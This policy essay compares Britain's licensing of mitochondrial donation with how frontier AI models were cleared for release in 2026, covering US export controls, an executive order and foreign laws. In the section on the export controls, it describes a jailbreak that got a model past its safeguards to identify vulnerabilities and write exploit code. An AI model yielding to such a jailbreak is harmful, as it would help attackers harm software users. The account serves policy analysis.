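# Mitochondrial Donation Licensing as a Model for Approving Frontier AI

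## Mitochondrial disease, the new treatment and the comparison with AI

Mitochondrial donation is a fertility treatment for women who risk passing on a serious disease of the mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. An embryologist moves the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor egg with healthy mitochondria, so the child has DNA from three people. The treatment was illegal in the United Kingdom until 2015, when Parliament made an exception for it. In 2017, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator that licenses British fertility clinics and embryo research, licensed the first clinic to offer the treatment. The decision followed four scientific reviews, public consultations and votes in Parliament. Each patient still needs her own approval.

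Governments and AI companies face a similar decision about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. They have to decide whether to release a new technology whose effects no test can fully establish in advance. The British process shows in detail how one state made such a decision slowly and with conditions. How far it could guide decisions about AI depends a good deal on the biology, which determined what the regulator could measure and how much of a mistake it could reverse.

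### Why the disease passes through the mother

Almost every human cell contains mitochondria, which carry a small genome separate from the DNA in the nucleus. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Newcastle team that developed the treatment, reports that this genome encodes 13 protein components of the energy-producing machinery and 24 RNA molecules. The nucleus holds the rest of a person's genes, including most of those that mitochondria need to work. Mutations in these nuclear genes cause about 80 per cent of childhood mitochondrial disease, according to the HFEA's *Third scientific review of the safety and efficacy of methods to avoid mitochondrial disease* (2014), and replacing the mitochondria does not help in these cases. The treatment is for mutations in the mitochondrial DNA, which cause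 disease in an estimated one in 5,000 births.

Mitochondrial disease can take many forms. The Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015) lists muscle weakness, problems with sight and hearing, learning disabilities, and disease of the heart, liver and kidneys. There is no cure, and children with the most severe form are likely to die young. A mother who carries the mutation may have mild symptoms or none.

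A child gets its mitochondrial DNA from the egg, because the few mitochondria that the sperm brings do not persist in the embryo. Newcastle Hospitals, the health service trust that runs the clinic, explains that a man can therefore have the disease without passing it on. A woman can pass the mutation to her sons and daughters, and her daughters can pass it on again.

Each cell holds many copies of mitochondrial DNA. A mixture of normal and mutant copies in one person or cell is called heteroplasmy, and its level is the percentage of copies that are mutant. Higher levels generally mean worse disease, but there is no single level at which illness begins. Newcastle Hospitals gives 80 per cent for the mutations in the first families treated, while Hyslop and colleagues associate levels above 60 per cent with an increased risk of symptoms. Levels may also differ between tissues, so a blood test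 is only a partial guide.

In some women, every copy of the mitochondrial DNA is mutant. All their children inherit only mutant copies, though not all of the children fall ill, as McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*. When a woman has a mixture of mutant and normal copies, what her children inherit depends more on chance. As her eggs develop, the mitochondrial DNA goes through a genetic bottleneck, in which a small sample of the copies seeds each egg. The proportion of mutant copies shifts at random, so it may be low in one egg and very high in the next.

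In preimplantation genetic testing, doctors use this variation to choose among embryos tested in the laboratory. The Newcastle clinic removes one cell from each embryo on the third day, measures its heteroplasmy and prefers embryos below 30 per cent. The method works only if at least one embryo has low heteroplasmy. The HFEA's *Scientific review: 2016 update* (2016) estimates that about 20 per cent of patients at risk have eggs containing only mutant DNA, so testing would find no suitable embryo.

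Embryo testing also offers little to women whose eggs carry mostly mutant mitochondrial DNA. Hyslop and colleagues measured the share of mutant mitochondrial DNA in what remained of 67 fertilised eggs from ten such women after the nuclear DNA was removed for treatment. Three of the 67 were below 30 per cent, and seven of the ten women had no eggs below that level. The group is small, and the clinic had picked these women because testing looked unlikely to succeed, but the results support its judgement.

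Even where testing works, the sampled cell may not match the rest of the embryo, the level of mutant DNA can shift again after implantation, and a healthy daughter may still carry mutant DNA in her eggs. A donor egg would avoid these problems because the child would inherit none of the mother's mitochondria, but the child would not be genetically hers. The regulator therefore had to weigh the risks against a specific benefit: a healthy, genetically related child for women with no other good way to have one.

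### How the two techniques work

Pronuclear transfer takes place after fertilisation. The embryologist injects sperm, normally from the same man, into the mother's eggs and the donor's eggs. Some hours later each fertilised egg contains two pronuclei, still separate, one with the chromosomes from the egg and one with those from the sperm. At Newcastle the transfer happens 8 to 13 hours after injection. The embryologist removes the pronuclei from the donor's egg, then draws the parents' pronuclei out of the mother's egg one at a time, each wrapped in membrane and a little cytoplasm, the fluid that fills the cell. The embryologist briefly exposes both to a fusion agent made from a virus envelope and places them under the outer shell of the emptied donor egg, where they merge with the egg. Each attempt therefore uses two fertilised eggs to make one. The embryo grows in the laboratory for five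 or six days before a doctor places it in the womb or the clinic freezes it. Hyslop and colleagues report that 127 of 160 attempts to replace the pronuclei succeeded.

Spindle transfer happens earlier, before fertilisation. In a mature egg, the chromosomes have no membrane around them and are attached to a spindle, a scaffold of fibres. The embryologist lifts out the mother's spindle with its chromosomes and fuses it into a donor egg whose own spindle and chromosomes have been removed. Spindles are harder to see than pronuclei, and early work risked leaving chromosomes behind, though polarised-light microscopes have since made this less likely. Newcastle uses pronuclear transfer in its clinic. Hyslop and colleagues suggest that spindle transfer might suit women whose eggs fertilise poorly, because the sperm would enter an egg with healthy mitochondria, but they have not yet tested this.

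Both methods move some of the mother's cytoplasm, which contains her mitochondria, into the donor egg along with the nuclear DNA. Pronuclear transfer moves more of them because mitochondria cluster around the pronuclei, according to the review *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA pathogenic variants*. The share of the embryo's mitochondrial DNA that comes from the mother in this way, called carryover, was below 2 per cent in the main experiments on normally fertilised eggs before licensing.

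Reversion occurs when the small share of maternal mitochondrial DNA carried over into the embryo grows to make up a large part of the total. In about a fifth of the stem-cell lines that researchers grew from such embryos, it replaced the donor's mitochondrial DNA completely, and nobody has established why. The HFEA's reviewers acknowledged that cells in a dish are a poor model of a developing fetus, but they could not rule out the same thing happening in a child. Descriptions of the treatment have changed accordingly. The Department of Health's 2015 memorandum to Parliament described techniques to "prevent" transmission, but the HFEA's reviewers in 2016 and the Newcastle team in 2025 called the treatment risk reduction.

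The effects of mitochondrial donation are also heritable. A girl born after the procedure has the donor's mitochondria in her eggs, along with any carried over from her mother, and the bottleneck sorts them at random again. In 2013 the HFEA's reviewers advised that women born this way have their eggs or embryos tested if they want children. In the United States, the National Academies recommended in 2016 that the first trials use only male embryos, which would have prevented the children from passing on their mitochondria. Britain rejected that restriction, and four of the first eight children born after the procedure there are girls.

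### The process in dates

The idea for the treatment came long before permission to offer it. Researchers at Newcastle University asked the Department of Health for regulations in 2010, believing the treatment would soon be ready. The expert panel in the table is the small scientific group that the HFEA convened to review the techniques.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2005 | The HFEA grants a research licence for pronuclear transfer |
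| 2008 | Parliament creates a power to permit techniques against serious mitochondrial disease by regulation |
| April 2011 | The expert panel completes its first review |
| March 2013 | Second review |
| June 2014 | Third review |
| February 2015 | Parliament votes for the regulations, which take effect on 29 October |
| 2016 | Fourth review, which recommends cautious use in selected patients |
| December 2016 | The HFEA approves clinical use |
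| 2017 | The HFEA licenses the first clinic, Newcastle Fertility Centre |
| July 2025 | The Newcastle team publishes results for the first eight children |

In a University of Manchester policy blog post the day after the December 2016 decision, Brassington (2016) urged caution with any technology that might affect later generations, but saw nothing inherently wrong with making future people healthier. The HFEA's decision had to account for both points.

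### The same question about an AI model

The expert panel asked, in general terms, when a treatment is safe enough to offer. It wrote in 2014 that research can never answer every question beforehand and can only reduce the risk. Developers of frontier models face a similar problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies uncertainty about downstream impacts as a particular difficulty in deciding whether and how to release a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". According to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, waiting for perfect evidence is not always possible, and acting on too little carries its own risks.

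In both cases, much of the risk also falls on people who never agreed to it. The patient consents to mitochondrial donation, but her child and that child's children cannot. A company and its customers agree on terms for an AI model, but a hospital that a criminal attacks with the model's help did not agree to them. The cases differ somewhat morally, because the hospital and its patients already existed, whereas a child harmed by reversion would very likely never have existed without the treatment. It is therefore hard to say that the treatment left that child worse off.

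Mistakes may be permanent in either field. Even if the HFEA stopped new treatments tomorrow, daughters already born could still pass the donated mitochondria to their own children. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, so its release is easier to reverse than a birth, though any damage already done remains. The company can't switch off every copy of an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep the trained parameters. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so holding back one closed model may delay the spread of similar capabilities by only months.

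No published work appears to apply the mitochondrial donation process itself to AI, so the comparison here rests on the two records. Baroness Harding (2026) made a related proposal in the House of Lords debate *AI Systems: Risks*, where she offered the Warnock report of 1984 as a model. That report was the basis for British embryo law and for the HFEA. She said the UK's AI Security Institute studies what models do, but somebody also has to decide what they should do. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for approval regulation of frontier AI and sets out work that regulators would have to finish first. RAND, the American research institute, has compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

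Whether the British process should be a model for other fields is already disputed. *UK's approval of mitochondrial donation shows how decisions on gene editing can be made* (Hawkes, 2015) reported that Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, saw the process as a blueprint for decisions on modifying the genome. Cussins and Lowthorp (2018) argued that it should not be a model for regulating heritable gene editing. That dispute concerns two kinds of embryo treatment, so applying the process to software will need even more care. There is still some reason to try. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, found that historical comparisons can supply useful frameworks and warnings even when the technologies differ substantially.

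The most obvious difference is scale. The Department of Health expected mitochondrial donation to help 10 to 20 families a year at first, rising to about 80, and by the time of the 2025 results the HFEA had individually approved 32 patients. AI systems had 700 million weekly users by February 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026), and the number has grown since. A committee can judge whether one woman's mutation is serious enough to justify the risk, but it cannot make a comparable judgment about each user of a chatbot. Treating few patients also limits the damage from a wrong decision, although rare harms take longer to detect. Harms from a popular AI model would be detected sooner, but they would also affect more people.

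Another difference is that people deliberately attack AI safeguards. Mitochondrial reversion may be unpredictable, but nobody is trying to cause it. In tests that the *International AI Safety Report* described in November 2025, sophisticated attackers got past AI safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

Finally, the HFEA was judging two named procedures, while a developer can retrain a model, add tools to it or widen access after release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* leaves open whether even safety cases, in which a developer sets out why a system is safe enough to deploy, suit a technology that changes so fast. Writing specific procedures into law has caused problems in fertility regulation too. In a paper for its advisory group on law reform, the HFEA (2022) complained that the Act can be too prescriptive, citing mitochondrial donation, which is regulated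 by specifying a technique. The expert panel had met this problem in 2016. It thought polar body transfer, which takes the mother's chromosomes from a tiny cell that the egg sheds as it matures, showed great promise for minimising carryover, but the regulations did not permit it.

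## How frontier AI models are cleared for release in 2026

The United States has no equivalent of the HFEA for AI, and no federal statute requires companies to get permission before releasing a frontier model. During 2026, however, federal officials used an executive order, export controls and informal requests to influence when several leading models came out and who could use them. Most leading developers are American, so these decisions matter well beyond the United States.

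### From Mythos to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and offered it only to selected technology companies. Anthropic limited access because the model could find and potentially exploit software vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The conservative site NewsBusters adds in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) that Mythos had reportedly exposed thousands of serious flaws across the big technology companies. Anthropic helped the affected companies repair them through Project Glasswing.

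The White House then considered formalizing this kind of caution. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that risky new models should be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company may sell it. Two days later, Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) described a narrower draft that would not require government approval.

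President Donald Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony after the White House had sent out invitations, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). An earlier version of the order had given the government 90 days to review a model, but the version Trump signed on 2 June reduced this to 30 days. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

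### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Much of the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concerns the defence of computer networks. Section 3, on the release of frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary framework.

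The test measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses it.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners receive the model before the public does and use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order does not set a length for the partners' stage.

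The order does not define what a safe model is or give any official the power to refuse a release. Under section 3(c), the section cannot be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer that disputes the NSA director's designation cannot use the order to challenge it in court, because under section 5(c) the order creates no enforceable right.

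Its scope is also narrow, because the test covers cyber capabilities but not, for instance, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Sacks said the order was meant for models that represent "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not for incremental versions of existing ones.

The order gives no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, as Axios' *AI+ Government* pointed out in June. The omission surprised people who follow the field, because CAISI had been testing models since the Biden administration. In May the Commerce Department had announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described as a sharp change of direction. According to a person familiar with the matter,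 CAISI then had to take its announcement down while the White House worked on the order. Within weeks, however, CAISI was testing the models at the centre of both disputes that summer.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was released for general use. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

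On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The department acted under export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and not under the executive order.

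Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the directive, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., did not explain the security concern in any detail. The cause turned out to be a report from Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

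Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. If its results are right, though, the government withdrew a product over something people could already do with other products on the market. Any approval body for AI would have to decide whether to judge a model by everything it can do or only by what it adds to what existing models can do.

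Testing before release did not prevent the dispute. In the weeks before launch, the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped to attack Fable's safeguards, in a programme totalling thousands of hours. Three days after the model came out, the US government acted on one outside report.

The administration set the terms for Fable's return informally. In a statement quoted by InfoQ (2026), Sacks wrote that it hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue so that Fable could go "back into general release". Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

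Mythos returned first, on 26 June, when the government allowed Anthropic to supply it to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have Mythos.

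Anthropic promised at the same time that, for models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards and assign staff and computing power to government testing. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how much work an attack would still take, and how easily someone else could find the technique.

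### The preview and clearance of GPT-5.6

The government stepped in earlier with the next major model, GPT-5.6. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cyber security and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to release the model only to a few partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

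OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 participating companies, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government. The difference matters because choosing who may use a model is a large part of what a licensing authority does.

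OpenAI said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default, and argued that the process kept the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer networks. GPT-5.6 fell below the critical level of cyber capability under OpenAI's own internal standard. However, the company conceded that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

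CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official rejected that description in the same article, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decided timing and scope. The broad launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

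### The unpublished framework of August

The White House finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and went through it with selected companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the meetings.

The framework reportedly defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log every access. Officials from several offices would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their finished form, which should make the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems they reveal.

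The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. This exclusion protects developers who publish their models, but it is hard to reconcile with the aim of catching dangerous capabilities early, because a developer cannot undo an open-weight release.

The order allowed the government to classify the test and the threshold, but it did not classify the framework. A White House official nevertheless told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the August meeting accepted the arrangement, while smaller laboratories objected to rules they could not see. By September, a coalition from the left and the right was calling for publication. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework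 is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers.

This makes later releases hard to assess from outside. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's critical level for cyber capability. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the launch to add safety testing and released the model to a limited set of organisations before opening it to paying customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch assesses Astra against the company's own rules and does not mention a government review. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at about the same time. Officials may or may not have examined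 these models under the framework.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics call the arrangement de facto licensing, meaning that the government controls release as a licence would, although no statute creates one. Adam Conner makes this case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that opposes much of what the administration does. Conner argues that the administration's steps add up to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The administration now sets the standard, influences who gets early access and affects the release date. After what happened to Anthropic, other companies have reason to treat a government request as an order.

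Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects to unchecked discretion. If outsiders cannot see the rules, officials could favour a friendly company or name one political party a trusted partner and not the other. Anthropic made a similar complaint in June. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

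In the administration's defense, Sacks stressed that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime. The White House science office denied that the government was overseeing all new models and said such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

They are right about the text of the order, but the export controls are harder to reconcile with their view. Anthropic needed a licence for the 18 days before 30 June. Strictly, the licence governed access by foreigners rather than release, but Anthropic could not separate the two, so the effect was a ban. The executive order did not prevent this, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5(a) preserves every power that departments already hold under other laws.

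GPT-5.6 is a less clear case because OpenAI complied with a request, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. Bove, citing Politico, writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. If those requests came before 12 June, OpenAI had just seen Anthropic receive a directive after resisting them. De facto licensing seems a fair name for what happened in June and July. The term may also fit the releases since then, but that depends on a document that the public cannot read.

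### What other laws require before release

American states have required disclosure rather than approval. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, by the time they release a new model, a report summarising their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. No official reviews the model before release, but the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

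The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, went further than California's law and would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It does not need the Commission's approval to release the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach these duties, and it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

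China comes closest to requiring a licence. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China decides whether a public chatbot may launch. An official technical document from 2024 lists the risks to test for, many of them political, and requires 90 per cent of sampled answers to pass. This standard is public, unlike the American threshold for dangerous cyber capability, which is secret.

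### The British position

The UK does not require approval to release a frontier AI model, although it requires separate approval for each mitochondrial donation patient. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot block a release.

In a speech on 30 November 2026, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wants governments to agree that people must always remain in control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would include independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles in place before a British AI bill.

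That same week, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to "a human-centred approach" to AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted the text after a meeting that King Charles had called, although the headline of LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* credits the UK. The principles are pledges by companies and do not give the government a say over release.

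The table shows who has the final say under each arrangement. Export controls have a separate row because they let the US government stop access, which the executive order does not.

| Arrangement | Who decides on release | Published criteria | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order and August framework | Formally the developer; the NSA director decides which models are covered | None: the threshold is classified and the framework unpublished | The order creates no enforceable right |
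| US export controls, as used in June | The Commerce Department | The directive gave Anthropic no specific details | Within the Commerce Department; the statute limits court review |
| California and New York | The developer | Disclosure duties in law; the developer writes its own risk framework | No approval to appeal against; courts rule on penalties |
| EU AI Act | The developer, though the Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model | Duties and computing threshold in the Act | EU courts |
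| China's interim measures | The Cyberspace Administration of China | The measures and a technical document with test scores | None in the measures themselves |
| United Kingdom | The developer | None with legal force | No official decision to appeal against |

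## The legal ban, the exception and the votes in Parliament

In Britain a company may release an AI model unless a law forbids it. By contrast, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 makes it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the HFEA. Some treatments are illegal even for licensed clinics, and mitochondrial donation was one of them until 2015, when Parliament approved a narrow exception.

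### How the ban works

Creating an embryo without a licence carries up to two years in prison. Placing an egg, sperm or embryo in a woman carries up to ten years if it is not "permitted", whether or not the clinic has a licence.

Section 3ZA of the Act, which Parliament added in 2008, defines permitted eggs and embryos. A permitted egg comes from a woman's ovaries and has unaltered nuclear and mitochondrial DNA. A permitted embryo comes from a permitted egg and permitted sperm, has unaltered DNA in every cell, and has gained cells only through the division of its own cells. These conditions exclude cloning, gene editing and eggs made from skin cells. Any technique invented later is also illegal unless its product fits the definition.

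Parliament allowed one exception to the ban. Section 3ZA(5) lets ministers make regulations under which an egg or embryo counts as permitted after a prescribed process to prevent the transmission of serious mitochondrial disease. No such process was ready in 2008, so MPs and peers debated the principle years before anyone could ask for the treatment. They also kept a second decision for themselves, because the regulations need the approval of both Houses. Neither House can amend the text, so members can only approve or reject it.

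The ban applied to treatment but not to research. Newcastle had held a research licence for pronuclear transfer since 2005. Researchers could not grow the embryos beyond 14 days or place them in a woman, but within those limits they could gather evidence about the treatment while offering it was still a crime.

### What the 2015 Regulations permit

*The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015) set out the exception. They describe each technique as two steps applied to two eggs, or two embryos, from different women, without using the names "spindle transfer" or "pronuclear transfer". For spindle transfer, the embryologist first removes the nuclear DNA from the donor's egg ("egg A") and the mother's egg ("egg B"), then inserts all the nuclear DNA of egg B into egg A. The wording for pronuclear transfer is the same, with "embryo" in place of "egg".

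These steps are allowed only if both starting eggs are permitted under the ordinary definition, so a clinic cannot repeat the process on an egg that has already been through it. Nobody may alter the DNA of the resulting egg or embryo. The HFEA must first determine that a named woman's eggs are at particular risk of a mitochondrial abnormality and that a child with the abnormality would be at significant risk of serious disease. A clinic's existing licence does not cover the treatment unless the HFEA expressly adds it.

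The regulations are looser about laboratory methods. They don't specify a time for the transfer, or any chemicals or instruments. "Removal" and "insertion" of nuclear DNA include any material that necessarily comes with it, such as "associated organelles", which makes carryover lawful, with no upper limit in the regulations. Parliament decided which DNA may go where, and for which women, but left the HFEA to decide how well a clinic must do the work.

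Under the other provisions, the donor is not a legal parent, and the child can learn only non-identifying facts about her, such as her medical history. Neither the donor nor the mother can withdraw consent once the nuclear DNA is in the donor's egg.

### What stayed illegal

A woman in Britain cannot have mitochondrial donation to treat infertility, even if her doctor thinks a donor's egg would help. Ministers would need a new Act to allow it, because their power to make regulations under section 3ZA(5) covers only serious mitochondrial disease. Jane Ellison, the public health minister, cited this limit when MPs warned of a slippery slope towards designer babies.

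Polar body transfer is illegal for a different reason. It would use one of the tiny cells that an egg sheds, instead of the spindle or pronucleus. The regulations require the DNA that goes into egg A to be DNA "which is not polar body nuclear DNA".

The HFEA's *Review of the safety and efficacy of polar body transfer* (2014), finished only months earlier in October, listed several possible advantages of the technique. The method might reduce the carryover of mitochondria. It was less likely than spindle transfer to leave chromosomes behind, and it avoided the drugs that embryologists use to loosen the cell's internal skeleton. A clinic might also use both a woman's polar body and her spindle or pronuclei, which would double her chances in each cycle. But there were almost no public data from human eggs, and the expert panel wanted experiments on them before judging whether the advantages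 were real.

The draft regulations that ministers laid before Parliament on 17 December 2014 did not include polar body transfer. That was defensible on the evidence of the time, but adding the technique later would take new regulations and another vote in each House. Lord Alton, who opposed the regulations, pointed this out in the Lords and asked why members could not consider all three techniques together. According to Alton, in *Extracts from the debate on the motion moved by Lord Deben*, a baroness called out "So it should" when he said that a third technique would need fresh approval.

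### Consulting the public

Public consultation began before anyone had drafted regulations. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that examines ethical questions in medicine, held fact-finding meetings and issued an open call for evidence for a review it published in June 2012, according to Ellison's written answer to MPs in Parallel Parliament's *In Vitro Fertilisation* (2015). The council found the techniques an ethical option for affected families if research showed them likely to be safe and effective and the families had full information and support.

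The HFEA ran its own dialogue between July and December 2012. It held workshops in Newcastle, Cardiff and London, surveyed just under 1,000 people, and organised two public meetings and a focus group for patients. An open online questionnaire drew more than 1,800 responses. The HFEA reported in 2013 that, overall, people thought clinics should be able to offer the treatment if it was carefully regulated.

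The government's consultation on the draft regulations, from February to May 2014, drew 1,857 responses, but 83 per cent of them ignored the questions and only stated support for or opposition to the treatment. The Department of Health attributed this to organised campaigns on both sides. Most of the 316 responses that addressed the details agreed with the draft, although they split evenly on whether children should be able to identify their donor. The department decided against allowing this, on the grounds that mitochondrial DNA does not affect appearance or personality.

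Opponents read the same consultation differently. Fiona Bruce, a Conservative MP, told the Commons that 1,152 of the 1,857 responses, or 62 per cent, opposed the treatment. She also cited a ComRes poll from the weekend before the vote, in which 41 per cent opposed the proposals and 21 per cent supported them.

These results are less contradictory than they look. Campaigners can fill a consultation with letters, so its totals are weak evidence of what the country thinks. The poll is harder to dismiss. Lord Deben, another critic, said that it used the wording people had met in the newspapers, whereas people in the HFEA's workshops had time to hear the science explained. People may come to accept the treatment once they understand it, or the organisers' explanations may have steered them, and the figures can't show which.

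### Ninety minutes in the Commons

The Commons debated the regulations on 3 February 2015. The government allowed 90 minutes, and the Speaker cut backbenchers' speeches from six minutes to four. It was a free vote, so the parties did not tell their MPs how to vote. Ellison reminded the House that there had already been three parliamentary debates and more than 200 parliamentary questions (Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Tuesday 3rd February 2015*, 2015). The Science and Technology Committee had also held a hearing in October 2014, after which its chair told her that Parliament knew enough to decide.

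Some MPs objected on principle. Bruce opposed pronuclear transfer because it destroys embryos, and she warned that changes passed down the generations could not be undone. Steve Baker, a Conservative who had met an affected family, argued more narrowly that scientists could resolve the remaining uncertainty only by trying the treatment on people. He said he could not accept that risk on behalf of children who did not yet exist. Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, asked him to weigh the risk against the certainty that children would otherwise suffer. Baker replied that he might have taken a different view of a cure for children who were already alive.

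MPs also argued about whether to call the treatment genetic modification. Ellison said it was not, because the government's working definition covered only changes to nuclear DNA. Opponents quoted a consultation document in which the HFEA had said that pronuclear transfer "involves genetically modifying a human embryo". Ellison accepted that the change was heritable and that there was no agreed definition of genetic modification. The term did not change what the regulations allowed, but it probably affected how alarming they sounded.

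MPs disagreed most sharply over what the vote would decide. David Willetts, a former science minister, said they were letting the HFEA decide whether to license treatment, not approving any treatment themselves. Sir Edward Leigh answered that the vote was "the final decision", because Parliament would be authorising heritable changes for the first time and treatment would follow. Leigh was right that Parliament never voted on it again, but approval was not automatic, as Willetts had said, since the HFEA took another 22 months.

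MPs approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 (UK Parliament, *Commons debate statutory instrument on mitochondrial donation*, 2015). Andy Burnham, now prime minister, voted in favour.

### Lord Deben's amendment

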